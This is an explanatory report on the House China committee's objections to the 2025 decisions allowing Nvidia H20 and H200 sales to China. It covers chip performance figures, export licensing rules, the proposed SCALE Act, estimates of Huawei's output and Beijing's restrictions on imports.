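# The House China Committee's Opposition to Nvidia H20 and H200 Sales to China

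## The chips, the committee and the decisions of 2025

In 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of chips for artificial intelligence, to sell two models to China: the H20, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, and the much faster H200. The US government was to take a share of the revenue from both. The House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the House China committee) objected both times. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed letting China buy chips slightly better than the best it can make in quantity, but nothing above that.

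### Training, inference and the two chips

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many small calculations at the same time. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes two uses for them, training and inference. Training creates a model by running vast amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers for users.

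According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the two chip properties that matter most for this work are how many calculations the chip can do per second and its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can move data to and from its memory. Training needs plenty of both, but processing speed is usually the limit, because a chip in training can use each weight it fetches on thousands of words of text at once and so spends most of its time calculating.

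Inference is different because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) divides the work into two steps. In "prefill", the chip reads the user's question all at once, and its processing speed determines how long this takes. In "decode", it writes the answer, and it has to read the model's weights again for every new token. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. A chip with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second needs 17.5 milliseconds to read all the weights once, so it cannot write more than about 57 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. Operators get around this limit partly by serving many users with each reading of the weights, but every user's conversation also takes up memory, so memory size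 matters too.

The H20 and H200 are close to each other in memory bandwidth and far apart in processing speed:

| | H20 | H200 | H200 as a multiple of H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Processing, 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 148 | about 989 | 6.7 |
| Processing, 8-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 6.7 |
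| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,832 | 6.7 |

The H200 figures come from Nvidia's published specifications, except the one for 16-bit performance. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half the entries in a grid of numbers because they are zero. This report uses the figure without the shortcut, which is half as large, as US export rules do. The H20 figures come from a trade press article, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. An official H20 datasheet is hard to find. When a would-be buyer posted *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?* on Nvidia's developer forum, a reply suggested trying the sales team.

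Total processing performance, the last row, is the US government's measure of speed. A chip processes short numbers faster than long ones, so the government multiplies the operations per second (in trillions) by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H20 that is 148 × 16, or 2,368, and 296 × 8 gives the same answer. For the H200, 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832, the same figure that the South China Morning Post reported from Bernstein Research, an investment research firm. The H200 therefore has 6.7 times the H20's processing performance. McGuire puts it at "over six times". The Institute for Progress writes "almost 6x", which is a little low by its own numbers, unless it meant the increase over the H20 rather than the ratio.

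Nvidia kept the H20's processing performance at 2,368 to stay below a US export limit. Arthur Chiao's Blog's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023) lists the limits that the government set in October 2023, one of which started at 2,400 for chips with middling "performance density", meaning processing performance divided by chip area. A score of 2,400 is equivalent to 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the H20 performs 148 trillion. This was the second time that Nvidia had redesigned its products to stay within the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the company made the A800 and H800 for China after the first controls in October 2022, and announced the H20 after the government restricted those two chips as well.

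The H20 is a cut-down H100, the chip on which Nvidia also based the H200. Nvidia disabled much of the H100's processing capacity but gave the H20 more memory bandwidth, 4.0 terabytes per second. The H100 has about 3.4, based on Nvidia's statement that the H200 has 1.4 times the H100's bandwidth. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, accordingly reported that the H20 would run language models over 20 percent faster than the H100. A limit on processing performance alone had allowed a chip that was poor at training but very good at inference.

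The H200 is strong at both, but it is no longer Nvidia's best chip. It belongs to the Hopper generation, which Nvidia has since followed with Blackwell. The size of the gap depends on the measure. According to the Institute for Progress, a top Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H200. Blackwell's total processing performance, the official measure, is nearly four times as high because it can also work with 4-bit numbers and is disproportionately fast at them. Few developers were yet training models with 4-bit numbers in late 2025, so the official measure overstated the practical gap. By the institute's count, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips.

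Buyers link chips together by the thousand, so a country's aggregate compute, the total computing power of all its chips, depends on how many it buys as well as how good they are. Seven H20s slightly exceed one H200 in raw processing, so numbers can make up for quality. But the seven H20s draw up to 2,800 watts in total, compared with up to 700 for the H200, and they need more networking to work as one machine.

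### How a chip gets an export licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules and grants licences. It keeps a list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and a company must apply before sending one of them to a restricted destination. BIS considers the item, the buyer's intended use, the reliability of each party to the deal and any intelligence it has on them, and it may consult other agencies. When it intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant in writing within five days of the decision. Under BIS's *Denial of license applications* (2024), that notice includes the legal basis for the refusal and any changes to the application that would allow BIS to reconsider.

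For many goods, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also announces in advance how it will review license applications. Under a "presumption of denial," officials expect to deny the license unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under "case-by-case review," they weigh each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applied the presumption of denial to advanced AI chips bound for Macau or for a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. A missile-technology rule in the Federal Register (2021) uses the same two standards, with a "strong presumption of denial" for the most dangerous class of rockets and drones and "a more flexible case-by-case review policy" for a less dangerous class.

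Under a presumption of denial, officials can still consider a license application on its merits and approve it, as the Congressional Research Service notes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made clear in 2023. An administration can therefore let a restricted chip through without changing any published rule. Changing the review standard mainly affects who applies. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved the H200 to case-by-case review, BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed.

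### The House China committee

The House China committee makes none of these decisions. The House set it up in January 2023 to investigate China's economic, technological and military progress and to recommend policy. It holds hearings, publishes reports and writes to officials and companies, but it cannot amend a bill or send one to the full House. Bills on chip exports go to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate. Members of the China committee can sponsor such bills as individuals, but they depend on other committees to advance them.

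Moolenaar, of Michigan, became chairman in 2024. In 2025 the ranking member, the committee's senior member from the minority party, was Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois. The committee was already looking at Nvidia before the H20 sales became an issue. In April 2025 it published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The Congressional Research Service cites the report as an example of lawmakers criticising Nvidia for not stopping chips from reaching China through third countries.

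Moolenaar's July 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is typical of how the committee works. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that Moolenaar asked for a briefing by August 8 on the licences, the number of chips Commerce expected companies to ship, and the department's risk assessment and enforcement plans. Such a letter can embarrass an administration, especially when the chairman belongs to the president's party, but it cannot stop a licence.

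### The decisions, April to December 2025

The H20 was an established product when the administration first acted against it. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made a million H20s in 2024, a figure the Institute for Progress uses in its count. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip in China, and Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing dated April 9. Khawam calls this a ban, and it had that effect for the next three months.

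In mid-July the administration reversed course and said it would again allow sales of the H20 and the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. This decision prompted Moolenaar's letter to Lutnick.

BIS approved the two chips for sale on condition that the US government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. The legality of this arrangement was soon disputed. The Financial Times reported the first licences on August 8, the date by which Moolenaar had asked for his briefing, and the 15 percent share two days later.

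Nvidia also hoped to sell a version of Blackwell in China, the B30A, with roughly half the performance of its top chip. Trump refused in November. Discussion then turned to the H200, and the Institute for Progress published its analysis on December 7, when the administration was about to hold a high-level meeting on the chip.

Trump announced the approval of the H200 on social media the next day, December 8. Boak (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump approves sale of more advanced Nvidia computer chips used in AI*, that the sales would go to "approved customers" vetted by the Commerce Department, and that Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, remained off limits. The government's share rose to 25 percent, which Bloomberg called a "surcharge" in *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) and Khawam called a tariff. Trump added that Commerce was working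 out the details for other chipmakers, including AMD and Intel. The announcement alone did not start shipments. BIS published the licensing rule only in January 2026, and by then the Chinese government had told its technology companies to pause their orders.

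## The committee's case against the sales

Moolenaar made most of the committee's case in three letters to Lutnick. In July 2025 he objected to the H20 sales, in August he proposed a general rule for which chips China may buy, and in December he challenged the reasoning behind the H200 approval. He did not want to end all sales. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* reports that in a speech on July 22 he accepted that selling chips to China helps make US technology the global standard and earns US companies money for their next products. He objected to the H20 because it "far exceeded what China could have otherwise produced".

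### Comparing the H20 with Chinese chips

In his letter of July 18, 2025, Moolenaar argued that officials should compare the H20 with chips "domestically available at a relevant scale in the Chinese market". Much of the public argument that month compared it with Nvidia's better chips, next to which it looks weak, and he called this "the wrong comparison". The controls exist to keep the Chinese military from developing advanced AI, he argued, so officials should judge a chip by how much it adds to what China could get without it. By that standard the H20 was a big improvement, especially in memory and therefore for inference.

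Moolenaar also argued that a ban on the H20 would probably not send Chinese buyers to Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, because Huawei could not supply them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Moolenaar compared this with the 14 million AI chips he expected US companies to deploy that year. His figure looks too high, since McGuire reports four to five million chips for Nvidia in 2025 and about three million for Google. But Huawei's output would still be only 4 or 5 percent of Nvidia's.

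Moolenaar also worried that the sales would hurt American AI developers. DeepSeek gives its models away, and he saw this as a strategy to capture the world market, as China had done in other industries. A sale that helped Nvidia could therefore hurt the US companies that compete with DeepSeek.

His evidence that H20s were already doing harm concerned two Chinese companies, and it is weaker than he made it sound. He wrote that H20s had "directly enabled" DeepSeek's R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and cited the committee's April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. According to the committee's later summary, *DeepSeek Unmasked* accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, stealing from US AI companies and running on restricted Nvidia chips. Nextgov reported that it also said DeepSeek had access to roughly 30,000 H20s.

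The fact that DeepSeek had the chips does not show what it used them for. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model from which it developed R1, on 2,048 H800s. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes a January 2026 letter in which Moolenaar himself credited R1's performance to Nvidia's help in getting the most out of H800s. H20s may still have contributed, since training a reasoning model involves generating many answers, which is inference, but that possibility is not enough to support the phrase "directly enabled."

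The other company was Tencent. A US rule forbids exporting chips for use in a "supercomputer" in China, defined as a system that can perform at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. Moolenaar wrote that Tencent had "almost certainly" trained its Hunyuan-Large model on a cluster above that threshold, which takes roughly 4,550 H20s to reach. His arithmetic is right, since an H20 performs 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second and 4,550 of them perform 200.2 quadrillion.

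But the source he cited, the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, puts the number at 2,703, based on a speed of 74 trillion operations per second for each H20. That is the chip's speed in TF32, a faster and less precise format for 32-bit data. The institute probably started with Moolenaar's number and revised it later, because a footnote in the paper still gives training times of 67 to 151 days, which fit 4,550 chips, not 2,703.

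The accusation that Tencent broke the supercomputer rule is weaker if the limit is 4,550 chips rather than 2,703. Under the lower limit, Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train the model, which the institute thought implausibly slow. Just under the higher limit, it could have finished in 67 to 151 days. Tencent's published instructions also mention H20s only for fine-tuning, a smaller step after the main training. The institute called a breach "very likely"; "almost certainly" overstates the evidence. The government did share the general concern. According to the institute, Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that officials had told it H20 exports violated the rule.

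### The Democrats' objection

Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a different accusation, that the administration was trading away security controls in negotiations with China. In their letter of July 27, 2025, they quoted Lutnick's remark to a reporter that "we put [the chips] in the trade deals with the magnets", meaning the rare-earth magnets that US manufacturers buy from China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that one might call the H20 controls "a negotiating chip". Yet when Meeks questioned him in June, Kessler denied under oath that he had approved any export controls to gain leverage in trade talks.

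Krishnamoorthi and Meeks argued that either the H20 was dangerous and the administration was now allowing its sale anyway, or it was not dangerous and the administration had restricted a major US company's exports to gain leverage over tariffs. Either way, they said, other governments would learn that US controls are negotiable, and allies would be less willing to adopt their own controls at Washington's request.

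This objection does not depend on how good the H20 is, so it would apply equally to a chip below Moolenaar's proposed limit. The legal part of the objection is weaker, because the statute that the two Democrats quoted also allows export controls that "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States", and the administration could argue that a deal on rare earths does so. The conflict with Kessler's testimony is harder to explain. Moolenaar's letters do not raise the matter.

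### The government's share of the revenue

The two parties moved closer in August over the 15 percent share. Moolenaar said on August 11 that there were "questions about the legal basis" for it, and Axios also quotes him warning against a precedent that "incentivizes the Government to grant licenses". Krishnamoorthi called the arrangement "a dangerous misuse of export controls", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. lawmaker slams reported Nvidia, AMD China export arrangement*.

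The Institute for Progress put Chinese companies' H20 orders in early 2025 at $16 billion or more. An official who refused the licences would be giving up 15 percent of that, or at least $2.4 billion.

Moolenaar's statement did not explain the legal problem with the payment. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application. Calling the payment a charge for a government service would probably not help. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on the exporter's use of the harbour. A percentage of sales also depends on the value of the goods and not on the use of a service. The government could argue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, though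 they did so to get licences. The two companies were the most obvious plaintiffs, but they wanted the sales to go ahead.

White House spokesman Kush Desai responded on policy grounds, saying the administration could "find novel ways of raising historic revenue" while protecting national security (Semafor, *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips*, 2025).

The administration used a different legal form for the H200. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so they can normally go to China without passing through the United States. The January 2026 licensing rule requires independent testing in the United States first, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). This makes the chips imports, which the government may tax. That month Trump put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips that includes the H200,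 with exemptions for uses such as American data centres.

A tariff on imports falls outside the wording of both laws. A court might still treat it as an export tax, because the exemptions leave it falling mainly on chips bound for other countries. The change also doesn't address Moolenaar's other point, because the government still earns more when it approves more sales.

### The rolling technical threshold

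In his letter of August 25, 2025, Moolenaar proposed a rule to replace case-by-case bargaining. He objected to basing the limit on what China may buy on the best US chips, for example by allowing sales of the fourth-best model or one with half the top model's performance. Such a limit rises whenever Nvidia improves its products, even if China has made no progress.

Moolenaar's rolling technical threshold would follow China's progress in chipmaking. Every year, US intelligence agencies would assess the best AI chip that China can make "at a commercially relevant scale". BIS would describe that chip by four measures it already uses: total processing performance, performance density, the speed of connections between chips, and memory bandwidth. US companies could then sell China marginally better chips. He expected Chinese customers to keep choosing US chips, and so remain dependent on them,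 without gaining much computing power.

He added a cap on quantity because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more, a danger he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". The cap would limit China's aggregate compute, from domestic and imported chips combined, to 10 percent of the US total.

The same technical limit would apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from US cloud companies. Moolenaar did not want to end these rentals, which he thought would also keep customers dependent. Unlike a chipmaker that has already shipped a chip, a cloud company can check who its customers are, record what they run, and cut off military users or anyone trying to train a leading model. In November 2026, Commerce issued a rule to block Chinese AI companies from using advanced US chips remotely. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the House China committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole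 China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The proposal's cap on sales conflicts with its goal of keeping China dependent on US chips, which requires US companies to sell enough to take business away from Huawei. The Institute for Progress argued in December that Chinese demand exceeds Huawei's production by so much that US chips would add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's. If so, Huawei would lose few customers to modest US sales, and the main argument for allowing them is the revenue.

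### The SCALE Act

Moolenaar turned the proposal into a bill, the Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act, which he introduced on April 15, 2026. The bill replaces "marginal" with a limit of 110 percent of the performance of China's best qualifying chip, so a chip sold to China could be at most 10 percent better. If the limit were instead read as 110 percent better, it would be more than twice the Chinese chip's performance, which would allow the H200 if the benchmark were Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C.

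The bill sets the cap on aggregate compute at 5 percent, down from 10 percent, and counts chips abroad that Chinese companies own or can use remotely. Officials would presume denial for any licence that would take China past the cap. The cap could matter more than the limit on individual chips. Moolenaar's December letter, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75 percent. On that figure, a 5 percent cap would hold China to less than 4 percent of the world total. The same Epoch AI count put China at about 15 percent. It covered only some of the world's computing clusters, but if it is roughly right, China is already far over the cap and every sale would face a presumption of denial, however weak the chip.

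To qualify as the benchmark, a Chinese chip must be designed and fabricated in China, in large enough quantities to meet at least 25 percent of demand from the countries the bill covers, which include Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba as well as China. If no chip qualifies, officials must refuse every application, and the bill never requires them to approve one.

Two Huawei chips, the 910C and the older 910B, show how the test would work. A Reuters explainer, *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, lists the 910C's total processing performance as 12,032 and its memory bandwidth as 3.2 terabytes per second. Huawei makes each 910C from two 910B dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, so halving those figures gives a rough estimate for the 910B.

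| Chinese benchmark | Processing limit (110%) | Bandwidth limit (110%) | H20 (2,368 and 4.0) | H200 (15,832 and 4.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 13,235 | 3.5 | Too much bandwidth | Too high on both |
| 910B (estimate) | about 6,600 | about 1.8 | Too much bandwidth | Too high on both |
| No chip qualifies | none | none | Refused | Refused |

If a chip has to meet every limit, neither Nvidia chip passes in any of the three cases. The H20 fails only on memory bandwidth. Its processing power is far below that of either Huawei chip, so the committee's case against it depends on treating memory bandwidth as a separate limit.

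The choice of benchmark greatly affects what else Nvidia could sell. With the 910C as the benchmark, Nvidia could design a chip for China with more than five times the H20's processing performance, well above the 2,400 limit that it designed the H20 to stay under. The 910B would halve that allowance, and if no chip qualified, there would be no allowance. Moolenaar's rule is therefore not always stricter than the existing one. The first assessment would also have lasting effects, because the bill lets the limit fall in later years only if the Commerce Secretary tells Congress in writing that a specific security threat requires it.

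It is unclear which row applies. Chips with Taiwanese dies would not count under the bill, and McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million dies for the two chips in Taiwan. McGuire also reports that outsiders do not know how many of the chips are made entirely in China.

The 25 percent test is also ambiguous, because the bill does not specify how to measure demand. Suppose Chinese demand in 2025 consisted only of Huawei's 200,000 chips, all of them 910Cs, and the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered early in the year. Huawei would have failed the test if demand were measured by number of chips, with 13 percent, but passed if it were measured by processing performance, with 43 percent.

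### The H200 and aggregate compute

The committee first responded to the H200 approval in a post on X, warning that the Chinese Communist Party would use the chip to build up its armed forces and its "totalitarian surveillance" (The Washington Times, 2025). Krishnamoorthi called the decision "a profound national security mistake" (The Vibes, *Trump sparks backlash over decision to permit advanced U.S. AI chip sales*, 2025).

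Moolenaar made a more detailed argument in his letter of December 12, 2025. Bloomberg had reported that White House officials were influenced by their finding that a Huawei machine, the CloudMatrix 384, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. Moolenaar replied that Huawei needed 384 chips to match Nvidia's 72, more than five times as many. He argued that anyone with enough chips can build one fast machine, but a country's progress in AI depends on how many it can build, so officials should have compared aggregate compute.

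He doubted that Huawei could make many 910C chips. He cited TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, which had found that key parts of the 910C came from TSMC and two South Korean memory makers. Because that supply had been cut off, he thought it "far from clear" that China could make the chip in quantity, "or even at all". He also pointed to a report that DeepSeek was training its models on smuggled Nvidia chips.

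A few days earlier, the Institute for Progress had estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 6.7 times and near parity, depending on how many China bought and how much US developers used Blackwell's fast 4-bit arithmetic. Moolenaar's original cap of 10 percent amounts to a tenfold US lead, and the bill's 5 percent cap to a twentyfold lead. Both caps apply to all the chips a country has, not one year's production, but sales on that scale would soon put China over both.

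McGuire used a different method and reached a similar result. He calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise produce in any single year before 2028 or 2029.

Moolenaar overstated the H200's lead when he described it as "generations beyond" China's domestic capabilities. On paper, it has only about a third more processing performance than the 910C. His description is defensible only if the 910C does not count as a Chinese product, and his proposed limit also depends on whether it counts as one.

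In all three letters Moolenaar presented himself as Trump's ally. He wrote that he had "strongly supported" the April ban on the H20, and in December he credited "export controls that President Trump put in place" with securing the US lead. Trump did cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and start the restrictions on chipmaking equipment, but the ban on selling China advanced AI chips dates from October 2022, under President Joe Biden. Moolenaar addressed his objections to Lutnick and framed them as serving the president's goals. The two Democrats, by contrast, accused Trump of "gambling with our national security".

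Moolenaar kept to this approach in 2026. When the administration blocked sales of restricted chips to Chinese companies' operations outside mainland China, he called the decision right in a June 2 statement from the House China committee and described his SCALE Act as a complement to it.

There is little sign that the approach got Moolenaar answers. He asked Commerce for a briefing on the H20 by August 8, 2025, and in December he asked for a second briefing by January 15, 2026, on the evidence behind the H200 decision. In its December 16 release, the committee mentioned only that it had requested the second briefing. Neither the committee nor Commerce appears to have announced that either briefing took place.

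## The case for selling, and the facts in dispute

The administration expected Chinese companies that could not buy from Nvidia to buy from Huawei instead. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that strict controls had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers market share and cost American companies revenue. As Khawam summarises the theory, the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips, because Washington then keeps some leverage. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

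### The argument for selling

By late 2026, some evidence supported the worry about Huawei's protected market. Eric Xu, a Huawei leader, said the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Huawei had also raised the price of one of its best chips, the Ascend 950DT, by 60 percent and was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). Huawei blamed the price rise on scarce components, but it would have had a harder time charging more if customers could readily buy Nvidia chips.

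The "addiction" Lutnick described comes mostly from software. Developers program Nvidia chips with the company's CUDA software, and moving to Huawei means adapting their programs to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which Epoch AI calls far less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

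A shortage of Nvidia chips could help Huawei improve its own. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips will find faults in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. Huawei can then fix those faults and design its next chips around what it learns. Nvidia improved CUDA in much the same way, with help from leading AI companies. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun at Huawei, but it is the best reason to think a ban could backfire.

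Sales to China also help fund research. McGuire reports that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls, and Moolenaar accepted in 2025 that such income helps pay for new products. But the argument is weaker when chips are scarce. McGuire notes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, so some of the chips it makes for China may replace chips it could sell elsewhere.

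McGuire wants to ban all AI chip exports to China. Writing about the January 2026 licensing rule, he said no export policy can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". His ban would also cover the slightly better chips that Moolenaar would allow. He believes any American chip adds to a supply that Chinese factories cannot provide by themselves.

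Some American developers that compete with Chinese AI companies also support restrictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the exports to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

### How close Huawei is

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which needs 384 chips to match 72 of Nvidia's, was reportedly one reason for the H200 decision. White House officials also expected production of Huawei's 910C chip to rise to "a few million" in 2026. In his December 2025 letter for the House China committee, Moolenaar conceded that the CloudMatrix is faster than its Nvidia rival on one benchmark, but McGuire doubted that Huawei could build many. Even with generous assumptions about the company's chip output, he estimated that it would build fewer than 5,000 by 2027, compared with nearly 300,000 similar Nvidia machines.

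Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, is slower than the 910C. It performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance of 8,000, compared with 12,032 for the 910C and 15,832 for the H200. According to Epoch AI, this is because many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while the 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, especially on a less mature production line, so Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller to get more working chips. The H200 has about twice the processing performance of the best chip Huawei can make mainly in China.

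The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller. The 950DT, which Huawei planned to release in late 2026, has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, the same as the H20. If it became the benchmark under Moolenaar's SCALE Act, the bandwidth limit would rise to 4.4 terabytes per second, and the H20 would be within the limits for both bandwidth and processing performance.

Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes differ widely:

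| Source of estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | not given |
| White House, as reported in December 2025 | not given | "a few million" 910Cs |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

If Epoch AI is right, the Commerce figure that Moolenaar relied on was a quarter of Huawei's actual output in 2025. SemiAnalysis had projected 805,000 chips, almost the same number as Epoch AI, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Foreign parts may explain some of the difference, because Huawei had stockpiled TSMC dies and Korean memory.

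The White House forecast was further off, in the other direction. Only about 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 are 910Cs. The forecast also looked high when officials used it. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* recounts that Bloomberg had reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to distribute about 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for at most 800,000 910Cs, which use two dies each. Epoch AI estimated its 2026 total mainly from how much memory Huawei can get, but the total matches the 1.5 million chips that Huawei reportedly expected to ship.

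The committee's side was right about aggregate compute. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power. That figure is at most 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty. McGuire had predicted under 3 percent in his median case and about 4 percent in his high case. Even the three million 910Cs that the White House forecast would have given Huawei only about a tenth of Nvidia's output.

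Huawei also faces a memory shortage. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the US restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, but it could grow quickly after that. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. H200 sales would therefore help China most in the next few years, while its own chip production is still short of memory.

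### What Beijing allowed in

Sacks's argument assumes that the Chinese government will let companies buy American chips. After the administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese officials told companies not to buy them, citing security concerns. When Trump approved H200 sales in December, officials called emergency meetings and told technology companies to pause their orders. By January 2026, Sacks himself was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

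McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The approval of the H200 fits that reading, but China kept restricting imports afterward, possibly to hold out for Blackwell. AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis offered a simpler explanation, that China wants its own chip industry and, in the meantime, the best foreign chips. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, made a similar point in January, saying that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

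The terms Beijing reportedly set in July 2026 fit Kourabi's explanation. Officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. That let developers use American chips for the work Huawei's chips do worst, and kept much of the inference market for Chinese chipmakers. These details were first reported by The Information and come here from a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

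Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. BIS does not appear to have published a total for all 10 companies.

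By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, one person told Reuters. Two people said that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those 600,000 chips would have roughly two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for 2026.

Nvidia's revenue is more consistent with several companies having 10,000 chips each than with sales of 600,000. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A year earlier, a server with eight H200s cost roughly $300,000 on China's unofficial market, or just under $40,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 60,000 chips, and 600,000 would have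 brought in more than $20 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before, and Commerce had issued new export rules the previous day.

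Huawei did get a protected market, but in 2026 Beijing did at least as much as Washington to protect it. Supporters of the sales can reply that Washington caused the distrust by reversing its H20 policy within three months. Khawam lists such unreliability among Beijing's reasons for hesitating, along with the 25 percent tariff. Either way, American approval no longer guarantees that Chinese companies can buy the chips.

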